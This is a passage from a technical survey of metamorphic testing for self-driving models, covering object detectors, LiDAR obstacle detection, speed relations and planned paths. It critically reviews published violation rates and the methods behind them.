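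A tester could count episodes instead of frames, treating each unbroken run of violating frames as one event and recording how long it lasts. Rambo's 4,112 violating frames might be five long failures or a thousand brief ones. The difference matters for safety because only a lasting error carries the car out of its lane. Tian and colleagues write that many of the errors could lead to fatal crashes, but they illustrate this with individual images and give no count of the dangerous cases. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues report how many of the violations were consecutive.

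## Relations for object detectors and laser scanners

A steering model returns one number, so a tester can compare two outputs by subtracting one from the other. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position in the image, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. The list can get longer or shorter when the image changes. To test whether the output is unchanged, the tester first has to match the boxes in the new list to those in the old one.

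### Matching the boxes

The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a detector draws a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high around a car, and draws the same box 20 pixels further right after the image has changed. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels. Together they cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so

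$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{4{,}000}{6{,}000} = 0.67.$$

Two boxes match if they have the same class and their IoU exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. The threshold serves the same purpose as the tolerance on the steering angle, but it allows larger shifts for larger objects.

| Box (width × height) | Shift | IoU | Match at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 50 | 20 pixels sideways | 0.67 | Yes |
| 100 × 50 | 20 pixels down | 0.43 | No |
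| 20 × 10 | 4 pixels sideways | 0.67 | Yes |
| 20 × 10 | 20 pixels sideways | 0 | No |

An unmatched box in the old list is a lost object, and an unmatched box in the new list is an extra one. Many studies summarize the comparison in a single score, mean average precision (mAP). It compares the detector's boxes with reference boxes, which can be human labels or the detector's own output for the seed image. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a reference box, and recall is the share of reference boxes that the detector matched. The program goes through the detector's boxes from the most to the least confident and records precision and recall after each. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve is the average precision for one class, and mAP is the mean over the classes.

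### Where the boxes should be after the change

Adding fog to an image or changing its brightness should not move the bounding boxes that a detector draws. In *TigAug*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write this relation as an equality between *m*(*i*) and *m*(τ(*i*)), where *m* is the detector, *i* the seed image and τ the change. They measure equality with mean average precision (mAP). Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software, seems to break a relation of this kind. In *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module* (2023), Zhang, Towey and colleagues report that its camera module detected obstacles inconsistently when they changed the brightness of particular regions of the scene.

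When the change moves the objects, the boxes have to move too, and the equality becomes

$$m(\tau(i)) = \tau(m(i)).$$

If the tester slides the whole image 50 pixels to the right, every bounding box should move by the same amount, except for objects that leave the frame. This relation suits detectors much better than steering models, because geometry determines how far a box should move, while nobody knows exactly how the steering angle should change.

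A tester can also add an object. The new list should then contain one more box, and the others should stay where they were.

### Random points in Apollo's laser scans

A laser scanner, or LiDAR, sends out pulses of light and measures the distance to whatever reflects them. One full sweep produces a point cloud, which is a set of points in three dimensions. An object detector then uses the point cloud to compute boxes around obstacles.

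Zhou and Sun (2019), in *Metamorphic testing of driverless cars*, tested the part of Apollo that detects obstacles from laser scanner data. According to Apollo's specification, *3D Obstacle Perception*, the software first takes the drivable area, called the region of interest, from a detailed map. A filter removes the points outside it, such as those from buildings and trees. A neural network then groups the remaining points into obstacles, and another step draws boxes around them.

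Under Zhou and Sun's relation, adding a few points outside the region of interest must not make the detector miss an obstacle it had found inside the region. If *O* is the set of obstacles detected in the original scan and *O*′ the set detected after adding the points, then *O* ⊆ *O*′ must hold. The extra points could come from dust, sensor noise or, in their example, an insect 100 meters away.

They used scans that Baidu's engineers had recorded on one morning in September 2017, which normally had more than 100,000 points each. For each of three settings, they drew 1,000 scans at random, scattered 10, 100 or 1,000 extra points outside the region of interest, and ran Apollo on the original and modified scans.

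| Points added | Share of a 100,000-point scan | Scans with fewer obstacles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 0.1% | 121 of 1,000 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 1% | 335 of 1,000 (33.5%) |

Apollo lost obstacles from all four of its classes (car, pedestrian, cyclist and unknown), most often cars. In one scan, adding ten points made a pedestrian on the road disappear from the output.

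For simplicity, Zhou and Sun compared only the number of obstacles before and after. The test would pass if one car vanished and a false obstacle appeared elsewhere, so the true rate of violations can only be higher. However, they left out the tracker, a later step that follows obstacles from one scan to the next. A tracker may keep following an obstacle that is missed in a single scan, so a 2.7% violation rate doesn't mean that the car would ignore an obstacle 2.7% of the time.

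This relation follows from Apollo's own specification, so it is closer to the sine identities than to the expectation that a car should steer the same way in fog. If the filter removes every point outside the region of interest, the neural network receives the same points in both runs. A violation therefore suggests that some of the added points got past the filter or that a later step used the unfiltered scan. Baidu's team replied that "it might happen" and suggested training the network on more varied data. That might well help, but if the filter worked as described, the network would have nothing to learn from the extra points.

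Zhou and Sun reported the fault to Baidu on March 10, 2018. Eight days later, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Baidu replied the next day. Uber's car carried the same type of laser scanner as Apollo, and Zhou and Sun present their results as evidence that a self-driving system could misread data from such a scanner and miss a pedestrian.

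The two cases have little in common beyond the timing and the scanner. Uber used its own software. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. A relation that checks only whether obstacles disappear would have passed every scan in which Uber's software kept a box around the pedestrian, whatever class it gave the box.

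### Smaller changes to the same kind of data

Pham, Yang and Yang later tested whether detectors tolerate laser scanners' normal measurement errors in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024). They ran five detectors, including Apollo's, on scans from KITTI, a standard driving dataset, and moved points by less than 2 centimeters, which is within the error that manufacturers state for common scanners. These shifts changed the number of detected obstacles by up to 17.5%, and larger, more targeted changes altered it by up to 23.5%.

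One of Pham and colleagues' changes removes 60% of an obstacle's points to imitate repainting it from white to black, since dark surfaces reflect less light. The published version, *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, also reports shifts of up to 2.3 meters in the detected positions of obstacles that were still found. Counting obstacles, as Zhou and Sun do, would miss these shifts. These results are all maxima over several detectors and kinds of change, so they don't describe how a typical detector behaves.

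Testers have also adapted the image relations to point clouds. *LiRTest* (2022) applies affine changes and simulated weather. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) describes MetaLiDAR, which inserts or deletes objects, or applies affine changes to them, and checks that the detector's output stays consistent. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) takes 31 laser-scan perturbations from two existing collections, including strong sunlight and missing laser beams, and adds new ones, such as "ghost" points where there is no object.

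### Adding an object to a photograph

MetaOD applies the insertion relation to ordinary photographs. Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, paste an extra object into an image, such as another car on a road, and check that the detector still finds everything it found before. With *d* as the detector, *i* as the seed image, *i*′ as the image with the extra object and *o* as the detector's result for that object, the relation is

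$$\mathrm{mAP}\big(d(i),\; d(i') - o\big) = 100\%.$$

The pasted object *o* is left out of the comparison because it may look odd, and a detector that misses it might not be faulty. The pasted object must not overlap any object already in the picture, so that it doesn't cover anything the detector found before.

The procedure has three steps.

1. A segmentation program, which marks the exact outline of each object, cuts objects out of a large set of photographs. MetaOD keeps the largest 10%, because small cutouts are often blurred or incomplete.
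2. For each class of object in the seed image, MetaOD picks the cutout whose pixels look most similar and resizes it to the average size of the objects already there.
3. It pastes the cutout close to an existing object. If the detector then fails, MetaOD moves the cutout toward the middle of the group of objects, looking for more positions that cause a failure.

Detectors fail more often when the new object is pasted close to an existing one. In a trial with a picture of a bird and 50 photographs, random positions caused 1,454 failures in 14,850 images (10%), and nearby positions caused 2,529 (17%). Wang and Su suggest that the new object disturbs the image regions that the detector uses to recognize nearby objects.

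The main experiment tested eight detectors, four commercial services and four public models, using 500 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Wang and Su report 38,345 failures in 292,206 images, or 13.1%.

| Detector | Images | Failures reported | Failure rate reported | Rate for first positions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 38,939 | 6,060 | 15.6% | 12.3% |
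| Google AutoML Vision | 18,655 | 2,738 | 14.7% | 11.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Vision | 20,453 | 2,494 | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| IBM Vision | 13,280 | 1,515 | 11.4% | 8.8% |
| SSD MobileNet | 24,796 | 3,460 | 14.0% | 10.6% |
| SSD Inception | 29,072 | 3,988 | 13.7% | 10.6% |
| Faster RCNN ResNet | 70,754 | 7,442 | 10.5% | 8.4% |
| Faster RCNN Inception ResNet | 76,257 | 10,648 | 14.0% | 10.7% |

The last column is a correction calculated from MetaOD's counts. MetaOD makes ten images for every object the detector finds, which gives 282,820 images. The other 9,386 images in the total have a moved cutout, which is exactly the number of moved cutouts that caused a failure. The total therefore evidently leaves out the moves that caused no failure. Without the moved cutouts, the detector failed on 28,959 of 282,820 images, or 10.2%, even though the change should have made no difference.

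Some of these failures may be misleading. MetaOD compares each result with the detector's own output for the seed image, which can be wrong. If a detector mistakes a shadow for a dog in the seed image and stops doing so after the insertion, MetaOD records a failure although the output has improved. A box can also disappear because its confidence drops from just above the reporting cutoff to just below it. Wang and Su checked about 800 of the failures by hand and found only lost objects and false detections, with no wrong classes or badly placed boxes.

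A test can also meet the 100% rule despite a false detection. Suppose the seed image has three cars, and the detector finds them again with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 but adds a false car at 0.5. The usual calculation takes detections in order of confidence and reaches an average precision of 100% before it counts the false car, so the test passes. If the false car had a confidence of 0.85, the score would fall to 83%. MetaOD will therefore tend to miss false objects in which the detector has little confidence.

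Wang and Su compared the directions of edges in each altered image with those in its seed image to support the claim that the altered images look natural. The agreement was 98% to 99%, compared with less than 50% for two unrelated photographs. But nearly all of each image is unchanged, so the score would be high even if a car were pasted into the sky.

Wang and Su also trained SSD MobileNet on 900 road images from the Berkeley DeepDrive collection, then trained it further in three ways. With the same 900 images, mAP on 100 test images was 9.3 out of 100. With 900 failure-causing images added it was 10.5, and with 900 MetaOD images that nobody had checked for failures added it was 8.6. They call a gain of one point significant, but standard benchmarks have far more than 100 test images, and here it could easily be chance. They also reused the labels of the seed images, so the pasted car has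 no label, and the training penalizes the detector for finding it.

### Traffic lights

Lu and colleagues built TigAug to test detectors that locate traffic lights and recognize their state. It applies twelve kinds of changes to images and has metamorphic relations both for changes that leave the bounding boxes in place and for changes that move them.

| Family | Changes | What should happen to the output |
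|---|---|---|
| Weather | Rain, snow, fog, lens flare | Nothing |
| Camera | Overexposure, underexposure, motion blur | Nothing |
| Traffic light | Change the color, move, add, rotate, scale | It changes in the same way as the lights |

The changes to the lights themselves need some care. To turn a red light green, TigAug cuts the light out, changes its hue and flips it upside down, because the red lamp has to be at the top. To move a light, it pastes it one box-width to the side and fills the gap. If the box runs from $x_1$ to $x_2$ and its width is δ, the new label runs from $x_1 + \delta$ to $x_2 + \delta$. A rotation by 90 degrees keeps the center $(x_c, y_c)$ and swaps width and height, so the new left and top edges are

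$$x_1' = x_c - \frac{y_2 - y_1}{2}, \qquad y_1' = y_c - \frac{x_2 - x_1}{2}.$$

TigAug's scaling simulates a greater distance by adding a margin around the picture, for instance 320 pixels in width and 180 in height, and shrinking the result to the original size. The printed formula multiplies a box's width by *w*/(*w* + 320) and defines *w* as the width of the box. This must be a mistake, because a light 20 pixels wide would get a label about one pixel wide. The formula should use the width of the picture as *w*, which gives a factor of 0.8 for a picture 1,280 pixels wide. The experiments probably used the correct definition, because wrong labels would have ruined the scores, and scaling lowered them less than any other change did. When boxes are supposed to move, an error in calculating their new coordinates looks the same as a fault in the detector.

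Lu and colleagues trained four detectors on each of two public datasets, LISA (36,265 images after cleaning) and Bosch (10,300). They then measured mAP, averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, on unaltered and altered test images.

| Detector | LISA, unaltered | LISA, altered | Fall | Bosch, unaltered | Bosch, altered | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.615 | 0.422 | 31.4% | 0.283 | 0.163 | 42.4% |
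| YOLOX | 0.624 | 0.426 | 31.7% | 0.220 | 0.156 | 29.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.459 | 0.212 | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.081 | 48.0% |
| SSD | 0.315 | 0.168 | 46.7% | 0.057 | 0.037 | 35.4% |

The average fall is 39.8%, ranging from 17.1% for scaling to 63.9% for rotation. Motion blur (63.5%) and fog (50.3%) are also near the top. The fall for rotation may be so large simply because the detectors' training data included few lights mounted in the rotated orientation.

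These percentages compare average accuracy against the labels, much as DeepTest does. They are not violation rates, so they don't give the share of images on which a detector lost a light. They also include small shifts of the box, which count heavily for small objects. If a light is 10 pixels wide, moving its box sideways by one pixel gives an IoU of 0.82, which fails three of the ten thresholds, and moving it by two pixels fails six. A car would probably behave the same after either shift, as long as the detector got the color right.

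To retrain the detectors, Lu and colleagues added 20% of the altered training images for one kind of change to the original training set. mAP rose by 67.5% on average on test images with the same kind of change. It barely changed on unaltered images, rising slightly for three detectors and falling slightly for Faster R-CNN. They also trained detectors on all twelve changes together. YOLOv5 then scored 0.608 on the altered LISA images, close to the original model's 0.615 on unaltered ones.

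This gain is much larger and better supported than MetaOD's, but the same program with the same settings made the training and the test images. The detectors may therefore have learned what TigAug's fog looks like without getting better in real fog. The unaltered test images come closest to a check on real conditions, and the gain on them was slight.

### When a lost object is a fault

A lost object is usually easier to call a fault than a shifted steering angle. Many steering angles can be acceptable on the same stretch of road, but a person can tell whether a pedestrian is present by looking at the image. The detector's output for the seed image also shows that it could find the pedestrian. In MetaOD's tests, the pixels showing the lost object haven't changed.

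Some ambiguity remains, because somebody still has to decide how far a box can shift or grow before it counts as an error, as with a steering angle. The detector can also lose a parked van 80 meters behind the car with no effect on the driving, yet this counts as much as losing a pedestrian in front.

The harder case is an image change that hides the object. At a fog density of 0.03 per meter, the fog formula leaves only 5% of a traffic light's contrast at 100 meters. The red light is still there on the street, so the label remains correct, but the image may no longer contain enough information to detect it. In that case, a detector that reports nothing has interpreted the image correctly, although it would be dangerous for a car to drive on at full speed as a result.

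TigAug's images include many such cases. Two graduate students marked the altered LISA images that looked unnatural, after a trial on 6,000 images in which a third student helped settle disagreements. They rejected 27.9% on average, with under 10% for rain, exposure, motion blur and scaling, and between 32% and 56% for the other seven changes. In most of the rejected snow and fog images, the students couldn't make out the traffic lights. Without the rejected images, the original YOLOv5 model's scores fell less, so part of the reported drop came from tests that no detector could fairly be expected to pass. A tester can remove such images by asking people whether they can still find the object, which makes human eyesight the standard for the detector.

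## Relations for speed, planned paths and spoken answers

Drivers slow down in heavy rain and at night, even on a road they know well. For a model that predicts speed, an invariance relation would therefore penalize good driving. The tester can't say exactly how much slower the car should go, but can say that it should go slower. If *v* is the predicted speed for the seed image and *v*′ the speed for a copy converted to night, the relation is

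$$v' < v.$$

A directional relation like this requires the output to change in a stated direction. Steering can keep its invariance relation because the road has the same shape in the dark. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses both kinds. Five of its relations require the car to slow down, for example at nightfall, in rain or when a pedestrian appears. Two others require the steering to stay the same when the car, or the obstacle it is avoiding, changes speed.

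Unlike invariance relations, directional relations catch a model whose output never changes. An inequality with no minimum change is still a weak test, because a drop from 50 to 49.99 km/h passes, and a model whose predictions moved up or down at random would pass half the time.

### Traffic rules as tests

*A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) presents RMT, a tool that turns English sentences into metamorphic relations. A tester can write, for example, that if a pedestrian appears on the roadside, the car should slow down by at least 30%.

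1. It splits the sentence into an "if" part and a "then" part and analyzes the grammar.
2. It compares the nouns in the "if" part with a fixed list of things found on roads. "Person" has a similarity of 0.89 to "pedestrian", above the cutoff of 0.75, so RMT treats them as the same thing.
3. It matches the verb to one of three image changes: add, remove or replace. "Appears" becomes "add".
4. It extracts the direction and any amount from the "then" part, which here gives (*v* − *v*′)/*v* ≥ 0.30.

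RMT has three ways to make the transformed image. It adds an object by pasting a cutout at the edge of the road, which it locates using a map that labels every pixel as road, sky, building and so on. It removes or replaces something by editing that map and using a GAN called Pix2pixHD to redraw the scene from it. For night and weather, it uses UNIT, the same image converter that DeepRoad uses.

Deng and colleagues tested Epoch from the Udacity challenge and two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet101, which they adapted to predict speed or steering. They trained all three on A2D2, a German driving dataset, and used 942 of its images as seeds. The table gives the share of tests that broke each relation.

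| Change and expected behavior | Tests | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the roadside: slow down | 532 | 55.3% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| Speed limit sign: slow down | 425 | 57.4% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Pedestrian on the roadside: slow down by at least 30% | 532 | 97.9% | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Pedestrian on the roadside, then closer: slow down, then slow down more | 335 | 71.3% | 34.3% | 22.1% |
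| Lane lines removed: same steering | 476 | 0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Buildings replaced with trees: same steering | 604 | 1.5% | 42.4% | 0% |
| Day changed to night: slow down | 942 | 93.1% | 29.0% | 24.0% |

(Deng and colleagues also print 86.5% for VGG16's first result, but their total for that model requires 8.6%.)

Epoch slowed down for a pedestrian in only 45% of tests, slightly less often than if its speed had changed at random. It also had almost no steering violations. Together, these results suggest that it barely responds to objects in the scene, though it would have looked excellent if tested only with invariance relations. It did worse than random at night, predicting the same or a higher speed in 93% of the dark images.

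VGG16 and ResNet101 usually slowed down for the pedestrian, but only slightly. When Deng and colleagues required speed to drop by at least 10%, both models failed about 89% of the tests. They also slowed down about as often for a sign as for a pedestrian, so they may be responding to any pasted object. A tester could check this by pasting in an object that doesn't require slowing down, such as a mailbox.

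The tester chooses the percentage in the stricter rule. The traffic rules that Deng and colleagues cite require drivers to slow down but don't specify by how much, so a 96% violation rate at a threshold of 30% is little evidence about safety. The rule for the approaching pedestrian requires two inequalities to hold at once, and on the same images a second condition can only add violations. This could explain the higher violation rates that Deng and colleagues regard as evidence of hidden errors.

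For steering, Deng and colleagues allowed a difference of 1.39 degrees. They scaled this down from DeepRoad's 10-degree bound because they understood DeepRoad's angles to run from −180 to 180 degrees. If they are right, DeepRoad measured the angle of the steering wheel, which would explain how its models could exceed a 40-degree bound. VGG16's many violations with trees call for some caution, because Pix2pixHD redraws the whole image, not just the buildings. Redrawing the scene from an unedited map would show how much of the change in steering comes from the redrawing.

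### What drivers thought of the violations

Tian and colleagues had checked DeepTest's errors for false positives themselves. Deng and colleagues instead recruited outside drivers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The 64 participants rated 345 pairs of seed and transformed images, along with VGG16's predictions. On a scale from 1 to 7, they judged how real the transformed image looked and how reasonable the new prediction was.

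The images scored fairly well, averaging about 6 for pasted pedestrians and signs, more than 5 for night scenes and missing lane lines, and about 4.7 for buildings replaced with trees.

The ratings of the predictions are much less favorable to RMT. If the violations were real errors, drivers should have found those predictions unreasonable. But for most rules, the median rating for violations was 6, about the same as for tests that passed. Only the violations for trees and for night received clearly lower ratings, with averages of about 4 and 5. Overall, Deng and colleagues report a higher average rating for violations than for passes, which is evidence against their conclusion that the participants saw the violations as likely errors.

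The study is too small to be conclusive. VGG16 rarely broke the simple pedestrian rule, so violations made up only about 5% of those samples. Participants also agreed only modestly about the predictions, scoring 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The size of the changes may explain the result, since a driver who sees the predicted speed go from 50 to 50.5 km/h will probably find it reasonable even though it breaks the rule.

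### Comparing several altered images with each other

RMT's rule for the approaching pedestrian compares the seed image and two transformed images. Luu, Liu and colleagues (2022) extend this to longer series in *A Sequential Metamorphic Testing Framework for Understanding Automated Driving Systems*. They tested Chauffeur, Rambo and Autumn on Udacity images with a car pasted in, either driving ahead or approaching. They placed the car at nine positions, from 400 pixels left of center to 400 pixels right. One further series changed the color of the car ahead, and another added snow at five strengths.

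Their opening example uses Autumn, which outputs steering values from −1 (right) to 1 (left). Autumn returned 0.02 on the empty road, 0.02 with a red car ahead and −0.09 with a blue one. With a tolerance of 0.12, both results pass when the tester compares them with the empty road, although a car's color shouldn't change the steering direction.

Comparing red with blue shows the problem, but the difference is only 0.11, which is also within the tolerance. Luu and colleagues catch it because they use a stricter limit for this comparison. A series has an advantage when the changes go in opposite directions. If a red car moved the steering 0.10 to the left and a blue one moved it 0.10 to the right, each would pass when compared with the empty road, but they would differ from each other by 0.20.

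For each transformed image, Luu and colleagues compute the change in steering from the seed image, Δ. They compare it with the change Δ* for a reference image in the same series:

$$M = \tfrac{1}{4}\,|\Delta - \Delta^*|.$$

The seed image's output cancels in the subtraction, so *M* compares the outputs for the two transformed images. Luu and colleagues call a case severe if *M* exceeds 0.02, which corresponds to a steering difference of 0.08, or 2 degrees if an output of 1 means 25 degrees. They also report results for a limit of zero, but almost any change to the pixels pushes *M* above that. In the color series, the zero limit flagged every straight-road frame for Chauffeur.

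| Series | Chauffeur | Rambo | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead, different positions | 8.0% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Approaching car, different positions | 13.2% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Car ahead, different colors | 18.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Car ahead, with added snow | 35.8% | 15.0% | 1.7% |

Luu and colleagues counted these severe cases only on straight roads but evidently divided by the total number of frames, so the rates for straight roads alone are about a third higher.

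The series give a developer more specific information than a total would. Of the three models, only Chauffeur is sensitive to the color of the car ahead. Rambo and Autumn do worst when the car ahead is 200 pixels left of center, with severe cases reaching 13.4% and 15.1%. No other position on the left exceeds 8.4%.

However, the measure for position can flag sensible steering. Suppose a model steers 3 degrees right to avoid a car in the center and drives straight when the car is on the left. Luu and colleagues use the center position as the reference, so driving straight counts as steering 3 degrees toward the car on the left. That would be a severe case, although the model is driving just as it would on an empty road.

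Autumn's result in snow is surprising because, in DeepRoad's tests, it violated the relation on more than half of the snowy frames, even with far looser bounds. Luu and colleagues added snow as a simple overlay, which may be much milder than DeepRoad's snow. Still, the difference between the two results makes it more likely that DeepRoad's generated images, or the software that prepared them, caused many of Autumn's violations.

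### Relations written by language models

With RMT, a person still has to write each rule and choose photographs that suit it. In *AUTOMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) give both jobs to language models. They collected 38 traffic rules from Germany and 72 from California. Their system processes these rules with three agents, each a language model with its own task.

1. The first agent rewrites each rule in a fixed form: given a type of road, when something changes in the scene, then the car should behave in a certain way. Three language models each propose a version. GPT-4o checks the proposals with three yes-or-no questions, and the system keeps the best one.
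2. The second agent describes a recorded scene, including the weather, the type of road and nearby objects. The system adds the car's recorded speed and steering.
3. The third agent picks a relation that fits the scene, preferring those it has used least. Diffusion models then edit the image, and a video generator called VISTA turns the result into a short clip.

Three experts in metamorphic testing judged whether the relations matched the traffic rules, and more than 93% of their ratings were favorable. One objection was to a relation that requires the car to slow down at a 50 km/h sign, because a car already going 40 km/h has no reason to. Liang and colleagues answer that the third agent considers the car's speed when it picks a relation. RMT has no such check, so some of the violations it reports for speed limit signs may be false positives.

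AutoMT is a metamorphic test because it compares each model's predicted speed and steering before and after the input changes. The tolerance for this comparison depends on how much the six tested models' predictions vary, so adding another model to the experiment can change the results of the others.

Liang and colleagues compared AutoMT with three other methods on 384 short recordings from A2D2 and Udacity. One of these methods used nine relations that people had written for earlier studies, and the other two had GPT-4o write relations without AutoMT's fixed vocabulary. A test counted as valid if it passed automatic checks that the road type had stayed the same, the relation made sense and the change was visible. The last column averages the violation rates over the six models and both regions.

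| Method | Valid tests, Germany | Valid tests, California | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMT | 40.7% | 47.9% | 17.4% |
| Nine relations written by people | 50.4% | 38.8% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o without traffic rules | 36.1% | 32.1% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o with traffic rules | 31.5% | 19.6% | 7.6% |

AutoMT had a higher violation rate than the relations written by people for every model in both regions, by 5.2 percentage points on average and 14.3 at most. The larger figure in the abstract, "up to 20.55%", is the difference in percentage points between AutoMT and the weakest method on one model.

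Liang and colleagues attribute the gain to variety, because AutoMT's valid tests contained 46 kinds of change, while the relations written by people contained only nine. Some of the extra changes are extreme, such as a dust storm or a collision on the road ahead. These could reveal faults that milder tests miss, or produce images very unlike the training data. More than half of AutoMT's tests failed the validity checks, usually because the edited image didn't show the intended change.

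A study with 15 licensed drivers helps interpret the violations. The drivers watched 118 valid pairs of clips and judged whether the model's new speed or steering was reasonable.

| | Drivers found the behavior unreasonable | Drivers found it reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMT reported a violation | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| AutoMT reported a pass | 19.0% | 36.9% |

AutoMT's verdicts matched the drivers' in 66.2% of the cases. Chance alone would give about 50%, so the agreement is real but weak. Drivers accepted the model's behavior in about a third of the reported violations. In one, the model kept its speed in snow, and the drivers thought the conditions allowed it. The directional relation can also be too lenient. When AutoMT added a red light, a model passed the test by slowing down slightly, but the drivers expected it to stop.

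### Planned paths

Many newer driving models output a planned path, a series of points that the car should reach over the next few seconds. A tester can compare the path for the seed image with the path for the transformed image point by point. If $w_t$ and $w'_t$ are the two planned positions at time *t*, an invariance relation could require

$$\max_t \lVert w_t - w'_t \rVert \le b,$$

where the tolerance *b* is in meters. This avoids the problem that the same steering error matters more at high speed. But two very different paths can both be safe, such as one that passes a parked van and one that waits behind it.

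In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) score each path instead of comparing paths with one another. Their benchmark, navdream, contains 2,304 real scenes, each in ten altered versions. The image generator Flux changes a scene's appearance but is meant to keep its layout. The changes include heavy rain, heavy snow, dusk, motion blur and a toy-like computer-game look.

The score is an average of ratings for progress, lane keeping, comfort and safe distance in time, multiplied by penalties for faults such as causing a collision, leaving the drivable area or running a red light. It uses recorded information about the scene, and it waives a penalty if the human driver made the same mistake there. Wang and colleagues then compare the average score on original images with the average on altered ones. They never compare the path for an altered image with the path for its original,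 so this is not a metamorphic test in the strict sense.

The tests covered three planners. LTF computes a path directly, DiffusionDrive refines a rough path in steps, and GTRS-Dense picks the best from a large set of candidate paths. The scores cover five of the ten changes, because the other five served as training data for a comparison method.

| Planner | Original images | Altered images | Drop | Drop with DINOv3 |
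|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 | 76.0 | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 | 80.4 | 7.9% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 | 82.9 | 5.8% | 0.7% |

Part of the drop may be sensible caution. GTRS-Dense's progress score fell from 81.8 to 75.9, while its collision score fell only from 99.0 to 97.7. If the five changes include heavy rain or snow, a slower path would be right, but it would still lower the score. LTF's drop is harder to justify, because its score for staying on the drivable area fell from 92.4 to 87.5, and a car should stay on the road in any weather.

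The last column is for versions of the planners that use DINOv3, a large vision network trained on general images. Wang and colleagues kept its weights fixed while training the rest of the planner. In a separate test with a smaller DINOv3, the drop was 2.2% with fixed weights and 7.5% when they were adjusted during training. Training on ordinary driving images therefore seems to make a planner depend on how those images look.

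The small drops with DINOv3 also suggest that Flux rarely changed the layout of the scenes. Wang and colleagues call such changes negligible but support this mainly with examples. If Flux had often moved a lane or erased a car, the DINOv3 versions should have lost many points too. Most of the original planners' drop is therefore probably due to weaknesses in the planners rather than errors in the images. All these scores come from offline tests, in which no car followed the planned paths.

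### Answers in words

A vision-language model takes images and a question, and answers in words. Developers are trying such models for driving, where a question might be "How many pedestrians are ahead?" *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models under glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion, which blurs patches of the image as dirt on the lens would. The fog is made by mixing the image with a cloudy white pattern and, like DeepTest's, does not depend on how far away objects are.

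They scored every answer against a reference answer and compared the model's accuracy on clean and altered images, so this is again a comparison with labels rather than a metamorphic test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 1,117 questions from NuScenes-QA-mini about objects in street scenes.

| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
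| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 44.7 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 36.3 | 37.2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 43.6 |

Glare lowered the scores of three of the five models more than any other alteration did. DriveFusionQA, which its developers trained specifically for driving questions, scored slightly higher on every kind of altered image, though gains of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

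On 1,000 questions from French driving theory tests, no model lost more than 2.2 points under any of the four changes. This could mean the models cope well with poor images, or that they hardly use the images for these questions. Mammen and colleagues cite earlier research which found that such models rely heavily on language patterns when the image is poor.

Average accuracy can also hide many changed answers. In fog, Qwen's score on the theory questions fell from 55.8% to 55.3%, a net loss of five correct answers. Qwen might have changed only those five, or it might have got 100 answers newly wrong and 95 newly right. A metamorphic test would compare the answers to each question with and without fog and count the changes, without needing to know which answer is correct. If the answers were free text, the tester would need a way to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same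 thing.

One possible directional relation is that a model should become less sure of its answer as the image gets worse. Mammen and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On the street-scene questions, glare raised Qwen's calibration error from 49.5 to 63.4 points while its accuracy fell by 12.6 points. If Qwen was consistently overconfident, its average confidence was about 92% on clean images and 93% with glare, so glare did not make it less sure of its answers.

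## Whether a violation is a fault of the model

When adding artificial fog to an image changes a model's steering angle by 12 degrees, the tester learns that the model is sensitive to the added fog. The tester has to make four further assumptions to call the result a fault of the model.

1. The correct steering angle is the same for the transformed image as for the seed image.
2. A camera on a real road could record something like the transformed image.
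3. The model's developers intended it to work in such conditions.
4. The tolerance separates safe steering from unsafe steering.

Small doubts about each assumption add up. If each of the four assumptions held for 90% of the violations, independently of the others, only 66% of the violations would be faults of the model.

### Whether the correct angle stays the same

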